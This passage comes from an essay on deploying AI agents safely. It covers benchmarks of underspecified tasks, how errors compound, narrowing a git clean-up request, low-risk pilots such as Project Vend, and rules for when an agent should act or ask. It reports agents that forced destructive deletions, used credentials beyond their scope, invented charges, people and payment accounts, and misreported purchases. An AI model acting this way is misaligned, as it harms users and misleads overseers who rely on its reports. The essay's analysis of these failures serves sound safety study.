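*AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, October 2026) tests newer models and a different set of gaps. It adapts 48 practical tasks, such as setting directory permissions, transcribing audio and reporting on access logs. Each task has a full version and six versions in which the goal, the context or the constraints are either ambiguous or missing. Context means the inputs and sources the agent needs, and constraints are rules about what it may do or access. The five models were GPT-5.6 Sol and Luna, two versions of DeepSeek V4, and GLM-5.3. Each ran every version three times in each of four harnesses, for 20,160 runs in total.

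Huang and colleagues score completion and compliance separately, and a run succeeds only if it achieves both. A run completes the task if it produces the required result through the required steps, and it complies if it breaks none of the constraints in the full version, including any the prompt left out.

| Version of the task | Completed | Complied | Succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full instructions | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% |
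| Goal ambiguous | 25.9% | 94.3% | 25.0% |
| Goal missing | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% |
| Context ambiguous | 30.4% | 91.7% | 27.8% |
| Context missing | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% |
| Constraints ambiguous | 72.3% | 46.6% | 33.7% |
| Constraints missing | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% |

When the instructions omitted the goal, most runs ended with the work undone, which a user would notice. Agents given no constraints finished as often as those with full instructions, but every run that finished had broken a rule. In one task, the full instructions prohibited access to certain profiles, and the version without constraints omitted that rule but left the tools for reading those profiles available.

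The 0% is partly a result of the design. An agent can't reliably follow a rule that nobody has told it, and a new employee might have read the same profiles, so the figure is poor evidence of carelessness. It is better evidence that agents don't slow down when a rule is missing, and that users can't tell from the finished result that anything went wrong.

Asking questions would probably have helped little when constraints were missing. The agents received no answers to their questions, so Huang and colleagues estimated the benefit by replacing the result of each run that contained a question with the same system's average result on the full version. Estimated success rose from 12.5% to 36.6% when the goal was missing, but only from 0% to 3.2% when the constraints were missing, because the agents seldom asked about them. These estimates are optimistic because they assume that one question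 recovers all the missing information.

Based on their benchmarks, Ji and colleagues recommend naming the exact target in an instruction, while Huang and colleagues recommend first stating the permitted operations and data access. Both are good advice, but they guard against different failures. Seeing several matching targets gives an agent a reason to ask which one is meant, and some agents do ask. But nothing prompts an agent to ask about a rule it has never seen, so the person has to supply the rule.

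### How errors compound over a long task

A precise instruction can still produce a bad result if the task is long. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun et al., 2025) sets out the standard arithmetic. If each step succeeds independently with probability *p*, and a single error ruins the run, then a run of *t* steps succeeds with probability *p*<sup>*t*</sup>. At 99% per step, a 100-step run succeeds about 37% of the time.

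| Number of steps | All succeed at 99% per step | All succeed at 99.9% per step |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 99% |
| 50 | 61% | 95% |
| 100 | 37% | 90% |
| 500 | 0.7% | 61% |

The right-hand column also shows the effect of a check that catches and corrects nine errors in ten, which cuts the error rate per step from 1% to 0.1%. Over 100 steps, this raises the chance of finishing with no uncorrected errors from 37% to about 90%. Solving the formula for the number of steps gives the longest task an agent can finish with success rate *s*, which is ln *s* / ln *p* steps. At 99% per step, this is about 69 steps for an even chance of success, but only 10 for a 90% chance.

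The 37% figure assumes that steps succeed or fail independently. If they don't, as in the earlier coin-toss example, the same 99% success rate per step is compatible with any chance of a clean run from zero to 99%. We need data to find out where real agents fall in that range.

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an agent has a constant chance of failing in each minute of a task, with length measured by the time a person would need. The agent's success rate then has a half-life, and doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. Ord found that METR's early results fitted this model fairly well. The model predicts that the longest task an agent completes 80% of the time should be about 0.32 times as long as the longest it completes half the time. For 99% success, the ratio falls to about 1/70. METR's estimates for Claude 3.7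 Sonnet were 15 minutes at 80% success and 59 minutes at 50%, a ratio of about 0.25.

Ord has since withdrawn the constant failure rate, accepting an analysis by Gus Hamilton in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026). Hamilton had fitted a curve with one more parameter, *k*. A value of 1 means a constant failure rate, and a lower value means that the rate falls as the task goes on. Hamilton found values around 0.6, which would mean that agents do better on very long tasks than the half-life suggests, and worse on short ones. For an agent that completes one-hour tasks half the time, a constant rate puts the task length it can complete 99% of the time at about 50 seconds, while *k* = 0.6 puts it at about 3 seconds. A third curve fits METR's data slightly better than Hamilton's and gives a 99% length twenty times longer than his, so Ord considers these lengths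 deeply uncertain.

Even the finding that the failure rate falls during a task may be a statistical artefact, according to *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026). Suppose half of all tasks are hard, with a half-life of 10 minutes, and half are easy, with a half-life of 100 minutes. Average success is then 72% on 10-minute tasks and 25% on 100-minute tasks. A single constant failure rate that gave 72% at 10 minutes would give under 4% at 100 minutes. Nearly all the successes on the longer tasks come from the easy kind, so the failure rate seems to fall with length even though it is constant within each task. Ord raised this possibility in a footnote in 2025.

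Zhao also tested whether a step gets harder when it belongs to a longer task. The models had to start from a number and repeatedly multiply and add, using values from two lists. Qwen3-8B got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs when the task had 24 steps, but in only 573 when those steps began a 48-step task. With gpt-oss-20b, success on the first 48 steps fell by 31.5 percentage points when the task grew from 48 steps to 96. The longer lists in the prompt seem to have been the largest cause.

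When Zhao gave Qwen3-8B the second half of the 48-step task as a new task, starting from the correct intermediate value, its error rate fell back to that of a short task. This supports splitting long jobs, provided someone verifies the value passed from one part to the next. The evidence is limited because the models were small and did sums without tools.

A model's own mistakes can make later ones more likely. Sinha and colleagues gave models a dictionary that matched words to numbers. In each turn, the models received a word and had to add its number to a running total. Nearly all the models were almost perfect on the first turn, but within 15 turns even the best, Qwen3-32B, got the whole sequence right less than half the time. The researchers then rewrote the history to make a chosen share of the earlier answers wrong. The more errors the history contained, the worse the models did at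 turn 100, and larger models had the same problem.

Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering did not show this effect. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed stable even when all the earlier answers were wrong. Since many current agents use reasoning models, the effect may matter less now. But a reasoning model can still build on a wrong value from an earlier step, such as a misread date, if nothing in the prompt suggests that the value is wrong.

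So the 37% is an illustration, not a forecast for any particular agent. The true figure can be higher if errors share causes, and lower if steps get harder in longer tasks.

### Repair and its limits

The formula also assumes that agents never fix their mistakes, but they often do. *When to Intervene?* (Duan, Jia and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,403 errors in 1,259 recorded runs. Agents repaired 54.8% of their errors without help on desktop tasks and 32.8% on web tasks, but the gap is hard to interpret because the web runs used a different model and harness. Half of the successful repairs took no more than two steps on the desktop and three on the web. Newer models may be better at repairing errors, since Claude Sonnet 4.5 repaired 65.9% of its desktop errors and the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet repaired 45.6%. Small models can be much worse. In *ReflectPO* (2026), Qwen3-8B recovered from only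 18.7% of its erroneous steps in tests of tool use.

This is a serious objection to the arithmetic. If an agent fixes half of its errors within a few steps, interrupting it at each one would waste time and might make things worse. However, fixing only some of the errors in a run hardly helped. Agents completed 60.0% of the tasks in which they fixed every error, 18.0% of those in which they fixed some, and 20.6% of those in which they fixed none. Some of this difference may arise because easier tasks make both repair and completion more likely.

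Errors that agents don't fix promptly are harder to correct. Hu and colleagues restarted six models in their own failed runs, 0 to 25 steps after the decisive error, and let them continue. GPT 5.5 rescued 21.7% of these attempts and Claude Opus 4.8 rescued 23.7%. These rates are lower than Duan and colleagues' partly because Hu and colleagues used only failed runs, which excludes runs where the agent had already repaired the damage. The rates therefore describe the errors that agents leave unrepaired, which are the ones a deployer has to worry about.

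Most of these errors produced no warning. They stayed hidden for a median of 17 steps, and 60% became visible only at the last step. In one run, an agent auditing subscriptions skipped seven real payment profiles and made up the charges. Fifty steps later, the invented figures were in a saved memo and a draft post, and correcting the post would have left the memo wrong. The models could see only their 20 most recent screenshots, and no model recovered without a hint once 25 steps had passed since the error. The strongest models failed in more than half of their attempts even when the researchers told them where the error was.

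Better models may not remove this problem. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey, discusses the unproven hypothesis that stronger models make fewer but deeper errors, which self-correction is especially bad at correcting. This hypothesis fits the silent errors that Hu and colleagues found.

Repair also requires that the agent can still restore the earlier state. *AgentRewind* (2026) lets agents return to an earlier checkpoint and try another route, which improved their success on long tasks. A checkpoint can restore a file or a test database, but it can't unsend a message or recover a seat that another traveller has booked. If the subscription agent had published its post at step 40, discovering the mistake at step 64 would have led to an apology and a correction.

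Suppose that 5 of the 100 steps in the earlier example are irreversible, and that the agent repairs nine in ten of its errors on the 95 reversible steps but none on the other 5. The chance of finishing with no unrepaired errors is 0.999<sup>95</sup> × 0.99<sup>5</sup>, or about 86%. Even if the agent repaired every error on the reversible steps, there would still be about a 5% chance of permanent damage. A check before each irreversible step that catches nine errors in ten would cut this to about 0.5%. An agent's skill at repair is therefore a reason to let it do lookups and drafts unsupervised, but not deletions.

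### Rewriting "clean up the old branches"

Narrowing a task means settling what the request leaves open before the agent starts. Mergify's *the day my ai agent deleted 29 git worktrees* shows what can happen otherwise. A developer recalls approving a proposal to "clean up all worktrees", which are extra working folders attached to a repository. Git, which manages these folders, normally refuses to remove one that contains unsaved work. The agent had needed the "force" option for the first folder, which was already gone, and then kept using it in a loop that removed all the others. The developer permanently lost half-finished features. The branches survived, as the agent pointed out, but they held only the work already committed to the repository's history.

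A narrower version of the branch request could read:

> In the bookings repository, look only at branches on the shared server whose names begin with "feature/". Find the ones whose last commit is already part of main and is more than 90 days old, leaving out any branch with an open pull request. Show me a list of their names and last commit IDs, then stop. If I approve the list, delete those branches from the server, one at a time. Just before each deletion, check that the last commit is still the one on the list. If it isn't, skip the branch and report it. Don't delete anything else, don't touch local files, and don't use a force option. If a command fails, stop and tell me. You are finished when each branch on the list is either gone or reported as skipped.

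The agent can now look up which branches to delete. "Old" means that the last commit is more than 90 days old and already part of main, the team's main version. The second condition contributes most to safety, because deleting a branch that meets it removes a name but no committed work. Anyone with the recorded ID can recreate the branch, so a wrong deletion is usually easy to undo. The task is limited to one repository, one server and one family of names.

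The forbidden actions are those the agent might otherwise take to get past an obstacle. The ban on force options would have stopped the worktree loop, since without them Git would not have removed folders with unsaved work. Stating these bans matters because AM-Bench suggests that agents rarely ask about unstated rules.

The agent stops twice. It first stops after the lookups and before any change, when a mistake in the list would take only time to correct. The programmer should check a few entries against the repository, because the agent may have built the list wrongly. The agent stops again when its work passes a completion test that a short script could run. Checking each branch again before deleting it also limits how much errors compound, because the agent doesn't rely on what it found eighty branches earlier.

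The PocketOS agent had standing instructions not to guess, but it guessed anyway. Rewriting a task more narrowly leaves the agent fewer gaps to fill, but its tools and credentials still have to be limited in case it ignores the instructions.

One drawback of narrowing a task is that it takes more of the programmer's time. The short request took five words, but to write the long one, the programmer has to know how the team names its branches, how long work normally sits idle, and what counts as finished. The team can write the instruction once and reuse it for a monthly job, but if the job is a single clean-up of six branches, deleting them by hand is probably quicker.

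The rule will also permanently leave behind abandoned experiments that never became part of main. Many teams squash a branch when they merge it, combining its changes into one new commit. The branch's own last commit then never becomes part of main, so the rule might delete almost nothing. The team would have to widen the rule, perhaps by counting a merged pull request as evidence, and accept a slightly higher risk of losing something.

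The bigger drawback of the narrow instruction is that it leaves little room for the agent's judgement. A capable agent with more freedom might notice that an abandoned branch contains a fix the team still needs, or that two people have been solving the same problem, but an agent following the narrow instruction has no reason to look. When every condition is this explicit, an ordinary script could do the deletions, probably more reliably.

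One way to keep some of that judgement is to leave the agent's lookups open-ended and narrow only the changes it can make. The programmer could ask the agent to examine all the branches, suggest what "old" should mean in this repository, and flag anything that seems worth saving, but not give it permission to delete any. The agent can then be wrong about a branch without destroying it. The programmer still has to read the suggestions critically.

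## Why to begin in low-risk domains and how to choose one

Even a carefully narrowed task doesn't tell a deployer how often the agent will get it wrong. The usual advice is to find out somewhere mistakes are cheap. The argument for this runs as follows:

1. Before putting an agent to work, nobody knows how often it will make errors on that particular job.
2. Some errors cause losses that nobody can undo.
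3. Using the agent where errors are cheap reveals its error rate.
4. Knowing the rate is worth the delay.

Therefore, the agent should start where errors are cheap and move to costlier work only if its error rate is low enough.

The first two premises are fairly hard to dispute. In the experiments above, error rates changed with the wording of the request, the harness and the length of the task, so no published benchmark can give the error rate for one company's customers. The developer in the September case apparently never recovered the lost files. The third and fourth premises are easier to dispute, and an example with numbers shows how much the argument depends on them.

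### What a pilot is worth

Suppose the travel company expects 100,000 rebookings over the next year. Each one the agent handles saves $5 of staff time, and each error costs $1,000 in fares, hotel rooms and compensation. The company thinks the agent's error rate is either 0.1% or 2%, with equal probability. At 0.1%, a rebooking is worth $5 − $1 = $4 on average. At 2%, it is worth $5 − $20 = −$15. The average of the two is −$5.50, so handing over all 100,000 rebookings at once has an expected value of −$550,000.

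The company could instead pilot the agent on 1,000 tasks where an error costs only $10. The pilot would earn $4,990 at the low error rate and $4,800 at the high one, or $4,895 on average. It would produce about one error at the low rate and about twenty at the high one, which are easy to tell apart. (Rates that are closer together need larger samples.) The company would then hand over the other 99,000 tasks and earn another $396,000 if the rate is low, or stop if it is high. The expected value is $4,895 plus half of $396,000, or about $203,000.

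| Plan | Expected value |
|---|---|
| Hand over all 100,000 tasks and never stop | −$550,000 |
| Don't use the agent | $0 |
| Start on live bookings, and stop after 1,000 tasks if the rate is high | $192,500 |
| The same, but errors take three months (25,000 tasks) to come to light | $12,500 |
| Pilot 1,000 cheap tasks, then continue only if the rate is low | $202,895 |

The third plan is a fairer comparison for the pilot than the first, because a company that expected to lose $550,000 under the first plan would not use the agent. Under the third plan, a company that starts on live bookings and watches closely does almost as well as one that runs a cheap pilot. Most of the pilot's value in this example therefore comes from being able to stop, and only about $10,000 comes from cheaper errors.

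Starting where errors cost little matters more when mistakes take a long time to surface, as the fourth plan shows, or when they are rare and severe. Suppose the two possible error rates were 0.001% and 0.02%, and each error cost $100,000. The average value of a task would be the same as before, but the company would need about 100,000 tasks to see the same one error at the lower rate or twenty at the higher. On live bookings, that is the whole year's work, so the company would learn the rate only after taking the full risk. To learn it before taking that risk, the company would need to run 100,000 tasks somewhere errors cost little.

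The $203,000 also depends on the pilot's error rate carrying over to live bookings. The rate can get somewhat worse, because the work is profitable as long as fewer than 0.5% of tasks go wrong, five times the low rate. But suppose that a low rate in the pilot carries over only with probability *t*, and that the live rate is otherwise 2%. Each further task is then worth 4*t* − 15(1 − *t*) dollars, which is positive only if *t* is above 15/19, or about 79%. At 90%, the plan is worth about $109,000. At 50%, the pilot provides no information about live use, and a company that follows the advice can expect to lose about $267,000.

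### Choosing the first domain

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) gives official guidance on judging the risk of an agent's work in its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026). The government launched the framework in January 2026, according to MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), and revised it in May after feedback from more than 60 companies. The revised version bases risk on factors such as the scope and reversibility of the agent's actions and its level of autonomy. It also distinguishes agents confined to a sandbox from those that can reach internal or external systems, and read access from write access. A deployer can therefore make the same task less risky by limiting the agent's access.

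IMDA recommends rolling agents out gradually, with continuous monitoring, because nobody can anticipate every risk. In *A Three-Pillar Governance Framework for Safe and Trustworthy AI Agents*, Cheng, Cheng and Siu (2026) likewise recommend giving an agent autonomy only once it has demonstrated reliability. They illustrate this with a hypothetical email agent, which they don't present as a test. Recommendations like these show that gradual deployment is mainstream advice, but they aren't evidence that it reduces harm.

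Scope and reversibility describe how much damage an agent could do. The deployer also needs to learn from the first domain, so it matters how quickly errors surface, how easily someone can check the work, and how closely the domain resembles the intended later use. The table compares three domains where the travel company could start if it eventually wants the agent to rebook customers' flights.

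| Criterion | Restocking the office kitchen | Rebooking employees' work trips on refundable fares | Sorting customer email and archiving what needs no reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severity of the worst plausible error | A few hundred dollars of unwanted snacks, given a spending limit | A missed meeting or a night in a hotel | Nobody reads a message from a stranded passenger |
| Reversibility | Returns, or leftovers | Usually good while seats remain | Staff can restore the message but not the missed flight |
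| Speed of detection | On delivery | Within hours, if the employee gets the new itinerary at once | Weeks, or never |
| People exposed | Office staff | Employees who agree to take part | Every customer who writes |
| Ease of checking | Compare the order with the shelves | Compare the booking with the request | Reread the archive |
| Likeness to customer rebooking | Low | High, with the same tools and similar requests | Moderate, with the same customers but no bookings |

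Sorting email is the worst of the three places to start, even though no money changes hands, because its errors are silent and can affect any customer. The company could fix much of this by letting the agent label messages but not archive them.

A good way to choose is to exclude any domain whose worst plausible error is unacceptable, then pick the remaining one most like the later use. This is better than adding up scores across the rows, because a good score for easy checking can't make up for an irreversible loss. This method favours employees' trips over the kitchen, although the kitchen is safer.

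Even a pilot on employees' trips would leave gaps in testing. Employees know the fare rules, write clearer requests than most customers and are probably more forgiving. A pilot limited to refundable fares would also never test the rules on who may cancel a non-refundable ticket, which caused trouble in the earlier refund case. The company could close some of these gaps by extending the pilot next to customers with refundable tickets.

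### Project Vend

Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that evaluates AI safety, have tried something close to the kitchen option. *Project Vend*, which Anthropic published in June 2025, describes an agent that ran a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, used Claude Sonnet 3.7. The shop was a small refrigerator with some baskets on top and an iPad for payment. Claudius had to make a profit without going bankrupt, and could choose the stock, set the prices and talk to customers on Slack. It could also sell more than snacks, so the task was very open-ended.

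Several features of the set-up limited the damage the agent could do. People did all the physical work. Andon Labs played the wholesaler without telling the agent, and the email tool could not send real emails, so the company could not lose a real supplier if the agent quarrelled with one.

Claudius picked such a quarrel on 31 March, after it made up a conversation about restocking with "Sarah", a nonexistent employee of Andon Labs. When an actual employee pointed this out, the agent threatened to find another restocking service and claimed to have signed their contract in person at the home address of the Simpsons, the cartoon family. The next day it told customers that it would deliver products itself, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. It later recorded a meeting with Anthropic's security team that had never taken place. Anthropic could not determine what triggered this behaviour.

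Claudius also made up a Venmo account and, for a time, told customers to send payments to it. This fabrication was less colourful but probably more serious. Anthropic mentions no lost payments, but in a larger business the same error could send many customers' money to a stranger.

Poor decisions, rather than fabrications, caused most of the losses. Claudius quoted prices for metal cubes without doing any research and then sold the cubes for less than it had paid, which caused the steepest fall in the shop's net value. It announced that it would stop handing out discount codes but was offering them again within days. It also passed up an offer of $100 for a six-pack of a soft drink that sells online for $15. The losses were limited because the shop was small.

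A second report, Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), followed in December. Claudius now ran on Claude Sonnet 4 and later 4.5, and its inventory system always showed what each item had cost. Claudius could also compare prices in a web browser and collect payment before ordering. It still had no way to pay for purchases, so a person had to check each one first. According to Anthropic, one of the most effective changes was requiring Claudius to check the price and delivery time with its research tools before answering a request for a new product. Its quotes became higher and its delivery estimates longer, but both were more realistic.

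Adding a second agent as chief executive helped less. Discounts fell by about 80%, but the new agent approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them and tripled the number of refunds. Anthropic notes that both agents used the same model and shared many of the same blind spots.

The shop largely stopped having loss-making weeks and expanded to New York and London. Nobody can say how much each change contributed, because the model, tools and prompts all changed, and staff also grew tired of pressing for discounts. The agents still made serious errors. Two of them were ready to sign a contract fixing the price of onions for a later date until an employee told them that a 1958 US law bans such contracts. Claudius tried to hire a security guard at $10 an hour, which is below California's minimum wage, and it had no authority to hire anyone.

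Project Vend produced a list of failures but no error rate, because neither report gives the number of decisions the agent made and the number it got wrong. The travel company could not use a trial like this to tell an error rate of 0.1% from one of 2%, but it could learn which errors to count in its own pilot. Few people would have thought to test for an invented payment account, and Anthropic cites the variety of unexpected situations as one reason not to rely on simulations alone.

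### Whether the lessons transfer

The most serious objection to starting small is that success there may be weak evidence of success at harder work. Andon Labs' later trials give this some support. Its co-founder, Lukas Petersson, said in June 2026 that humans probably couldn't run the vending machine much better than the agent. He also said that agents do better at simpler operations, according to Lichtenberg (2026) in *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine*.

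Andon Labs' café in Stockholm, run by an agent called Mona that uses Google's Gemini, has struggled. Mona started in mid-April with a budget of $21,000, and within about a month it had spent more than $16,000 and brought in $5,700 (Landymore (2026), *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop*). It bought 3,000 rubber gloves, and it also bought 120 eggs although the café had no stove (Willison (2026), *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm*). In November, customers still made fewer than ten purchases on most days, and the cost of running the model often matched or exceeded the day's revenue (Tuutti (2026), *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit*).

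Profit is a poor measure of transfer here because the café used a different model from the vending machine, had set-up costs and may have too few customers. Memory is a better measure. Andon Labs blamed the needless orders on Mona losing track of earlier ones once they no longer fitted in the prompt. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) describes a similar problem at Andon Labs' San Francisco shop. Luna, an agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, wrote an attendance policy and then lost track of it while an employee was late for 17 of 23 shifts. Luna recommended dismissal only after Andon Labs told it to look up the policy.

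Anthropic had already reported that memory was a substantial problem in the first phase of Project Vend. One of the pilot's failures therefore carried over, although its success did not clearly do so. This makes a bad result in a low-risk domain more informative than a good one, unless the cause is easy to fix, such as a missing tool.

A pilot can also differ from later use in workload. Andon Labs had another agent, Vendo, buy supplies for a Fortune conference while about 25 journalists sent it requests. Vendo lost track of several orders, recorded items as bought when they were not, and ordered everything the night before. Petersson told Lichtenberg that it does well with a single task but not with a hundred at once. A travel agent that handles ten employees' trips a week could fail in the same way when a storm cancels 300 flights.

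The best response is to widen the agent's use in smaller steps. If the company moves the agent from employees to customers with refundable tickets, and only then to other customers, it can see which change raised the error rate. Zhu and Cai recommend widening an agent's scope only where there is evidence of limited authority, failure detection and safe recovery, though they call this a heuristic rather than an observed law. Smaller steps don't help if no low-risk setting resembles the high-risk one. In that case, the company could use shadow mode, in which the agent works on real cases but the harness records its proposed actions without carrying them out. This reveals wrong proposals, but not what would have happened if the harness had carried them out.

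### Delay, competition and the worst case

A pilot also delays the benefits. If the pilot above took three months, 25,000 of the year's rebookings would arrive during it, and staff would handle all but 1,000 of them. The expected value would fall from about $203,000 to $155,000, which is still well worth having. But if the company were already 95% sure that the error rate was low, handing over everything at once would be worth about $305,000, and the three-month pilot only $290,000. Starting on live bookings with close monitoring would be worth more than either, provided errors surfaced quickly. So delay is a strong objection to a pilot when there is already good evidence that the agent works.

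Delaying deployment can harm people as well as cost money. Utah has begun to hand prescription renewals to an AI system in stages, and a slow renewal service can leave patients without medicine. Where the existing service is failing people, it is a weak defense of delay to say, as is common, that those who wait keep the service they already have, whereas an error takes something from them.

Competition makes the problem worse, because a company that runs a long pilot may lose business to one that doesn't. The company may also not pay for all the harm its agent does. Suppose it pays only $200 of each $1,000 loss and customers pay the rest. Even at the 2% error rate, the company earns an average of $5 − $4 = $1 per task. It would deploy the agent whatever the pilot found, so it has no financial reason to run the pilot.

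Legal liability can restore that reason by making the company pay. Singapore's framework is voluntary, but organisations there remain legally accountable for what their agents do, according to Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI*. Competition is also a better reason to run pilots faster than to skip them. Checking every booking on the day the agent makes it would shorten the pilot without reducing what the company learns.

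The label "low-risk" can also mislead, because it often describes the typical error. Suppose 999 out of 1,000 errors cost $10 each and the other costs $1 million. The average error then costs about $1,010, slightly more than on the live bookings in the original example. A pilot with twenty errors would have only a 2% chance of including a $1 million error, so the company would almost certainly conclude that errors cost $10.

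Limiting what the agent can reach is a better way to deal with this than running a longer pilot, because it caps the worst case. The PocketOS agent was working in staging, but the token it found gave it access to the live database. Zhu and Cai argue that a laboratory agent that can run only approved procedures behind safety interlocks may deserve more trust than one that does less consequential work with unrestricted credentials. Andon Labs capped the harm to its shop workers by employing them itself, with guaranteed pay, and by having people review Luna's recommendation before carrying out the dismissal.

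### Whether the last stage should exist

All these objections start from the premise that an agent with a good enough record should get more autonomy. In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) reject full autonomy as the end point. They define fully autonomous agents as systems that can write and run their own code beyond predefined constraints, and argue that nobody should build them. They prefer semi-autonomous systems, which leave people some control.

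Mitchell and colleagues reviewed product descriptions, industry surveys, case studies and news reports, and sorted the claimed benefits and risks under fourteen values, such as accuracy, privacy and safety. They concluded that risks to people grow as users give up control, and that full autonomy has no clear benefit. They cite a false alarm in 1980, when computers showed more than 2,000 Soviet missiles heading for North America and people discovered the error by comparing warning systems.

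The claim about risk is plausible, although the review doesn't measure how much risk each degree of autonomy adds. The claim that there is no clear benefit is harder to accept, because the same analysis finds that accurate systems could make people more efficient as autonomy increases. Mitchell and colleagues would presumably answer that semi-autonomous systems can provide most of that benefit.

Their position also rules out less than the title suggests. On their five-level scale, an assistant that rebooks flights below a set price without approval is not fully autonomous, because its developers still decide which functions exist. Coding agents are harder to classify. The scale describes the top level as creating and running new code, which many of these agents do every day, but the written definition adds that the code must go beyond predefined constraints. Whether a coding agent counts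 as fully autonomous may therefore depend on its sandbox. In the September loss, the agent wrote its own deletion script and no sandbox contained it.

Deploying an agent in stages has no natural stopping point, because each good record can justify the next step. Mitchell and colleagues also warn that people are more likely to misplace trust in a system that is usually right, so a successful pilot may make reviewers less careful as the stakes rise.

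The worked example shows the limit of evidence from pilots. If an error could cost $1 billion, a task worth $5 would be worth giving to the agent only if it made such an error less than once in 200 million tasks, and no realistic pilot could establish a rate that low. When losses could be this large, a company should decide before the pilot which controls it will keep regardless of how well the agent performs.

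## Deciding when the agent should act, ask or stop

The controls that a company fixes in advance still leave many decisions to the agent. Before each state-changing action, the agent can go ahead, ask somebody, or stop. Asking and stopping both withhold the action, which is called abstention. Without abstention, the agent will eventually make a mistake such as cancelling the wrong flight, but if it always abstains, it does no work. Decision theory offers a rule for choosing, although the rule needs numbers that can be hard to get.

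### What a question is worth

Take the customer whose lookup showed two Friday flights to Denver. Suppose the assistant thinks the customer means the 6th, and is right with probability *p*. A correct cancellation is worth *B*, a wrong one loses *L*, and a question costs *q* in the customer's time and patience. Assume for now that the customer's answer always settles the matter. The options then have these expected values:

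- Acting is worth *pB* − (1 − *p*)*L*.
- Asking is worth *B* − *q*.
- Stopping is worth 0.

Acting is better than asking when *pB* − (1 − *p*)*L* > *B* − *q*, which rearranges to (1 − *p*)(*B* + *L*) < *q*. The left side is the chance of a mistake times the total loss from one, including the benefit the customer doesn't get. If this is more than the loss from asking a question, *q*, the agent should ask. Solving for *p* gives a threshold of 1 − *q*/(*B* + *L*), above which the agent should act.

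If nobody can answer, perhaps because the agent is running overnight, the agent can only act or stop, and acting is better when *p* is above *L*/(*B* + *L*). The table gives both thresholds for a benefit of $10 and a question that costs $1.

| Loss from a wrong action | Act instead of asking if *p* is above | Act instead of stopping if *p* is above |
|---|---|---|
| $5 | 93.3% | 33.3% |
| $100 | 99.1% | 90.9% |
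| $1,000 | 99.90% | 99.0% |
| $10,000 | 99.99% | 99.9% |

An agent that is 60% sure should ask in every row if it can. If it can't, it should go ahead when the loss is $5 and stop in the other rows. The tolerable chance of a mistake falls from 1 in 15 to about 1 in 10,000, even though the thresholds in the middle column look close together.

The reasoning is much older than language models. In 1957, C. K. Chow worked out when a machine that reads printed characters should reject a character instead of guessing, based on how bad an error would be compared with a rejection. Eric Horvitz applied similar reasoning to software assistants in a 1999 paper on mixed-initiative user interfaces. His example was a program that read email and could schedule a meeting, offer to do so, or leave the user alone, depending on how likely the user was to want help.

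### Where the rule breaks down

An agent often doesn't have an accurate value for the loss *L*. The PocketOS agent, for example, was wrong about both the stakes and the target. The stakes also seem to have little effect on whether agents act, since those in UnderSpecBench acted about as often on live systems as on contained ones. It is therefore safer for the deployer, rather than the agent, to set *L* for each type of action. A rough figure is usually enough to separate a $5 mistake from a $10,000 one.

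The second problem is that answers aren't always reliable. Customers misremember dates and tend to say yes to whatever the agent proposes. If the answer raises the agent's chance of being right from *p* to *p*′, asking and then acting is worth *p*′*B* − (1 − *p*′)*L* − *q*. This beats acting at once only when (*p*′ − *p*)(*B* + *L*) > *q*, so the value of a question depends on how much the answer improves the decision. Suppose the loss is $10,000 and an answer would raise *p* from 95% to 99%. Acting at once is worth −$490.50 and asking first is worth −$91.10, so asking helps a great deal, but the agent should still stop because stopping is worth $0.

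Users also get tired of questions. The twentieth question in an afternoon is more of a burden than the first, and users probably read it less carefully, so *q* rises while *p*′ falls. An agent that applies the rule to each question separately will miss this. An agent can instead ask once about a whole batch, such as what "old" means for eighty branches. It can also do a lookup before asking. The same formula applies to the lookup, with a much smaller *q*.

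### Where the probability comes from

The simplest way to estimate *p* is to have the model state its confidence. Another way is to run the model several times on the same prompt and see how often it proposes the same action. If nine runs out of ten pick the 6th, *p* might be around 90%. This multiplies the compute needed for each step, and it misses errors that every run shares. If the prompt contains a misread date, all ten runs may agree on the wrong flight.

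To check calibration, a deployer groups decisions by the agent's stated confidence and compares that confidence with the share of decisions the agent got right in each group. The expected calibration error is the average gap, weighted by group size, and is zero for a perfectly calibrated agent. Suppose an agent states 90% confidence on 60 tasks and gets 70% of them right, then states 60% confidence on another 40 and gets 50% right. The gaps are 20 and 10 percentage points, so the error is 0.6 × 0.20 + 0.4 × 0.10 = 0.16.

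Matsnev (2026), in *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*, tested three ways of prompting GPT-5.1 for its confidence in five settings and found errors between 0.24 and 0.66. The model was overconfident in every case. With overconfidence this large, the rule leads to bad decisions. An agent that states 95% confidence but is right 60% of the time will act when the loss is $5, because 95% is above the threshold. Acting is then worth an average of $4 per task, while asking would be worth $9.

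If an agent is right only 60% of the time when it states 95% confidence, a deployer with enough past cases to measure this can use the 60% instead. This correction doesn't work for the highest thresholds, because distinguishing a 99.9% chance of being right from a 99.99% chance takes tens of thousands of comparable cases, and stated confidence is nowhere near that precise. When a mistake could cost $10,000, the agent should normally ask, however sure it says it is.

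Confidence scores can also look more informative than they are. Researchers often judge a score by its AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen successful run scores higher than a randomly chosen failed one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. Matsnev combined GPT-5.1's step-by-step confidence into one score per run, which reached an AUROC of 0.90 to 0.96 on simulated household tasks. But a score based only on the number of steps reached 0.96 to 0.99. Failed runs tend to take more steps, so the combined confidence probably added little information beyond the step count.

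### Separating two kinds of doubt

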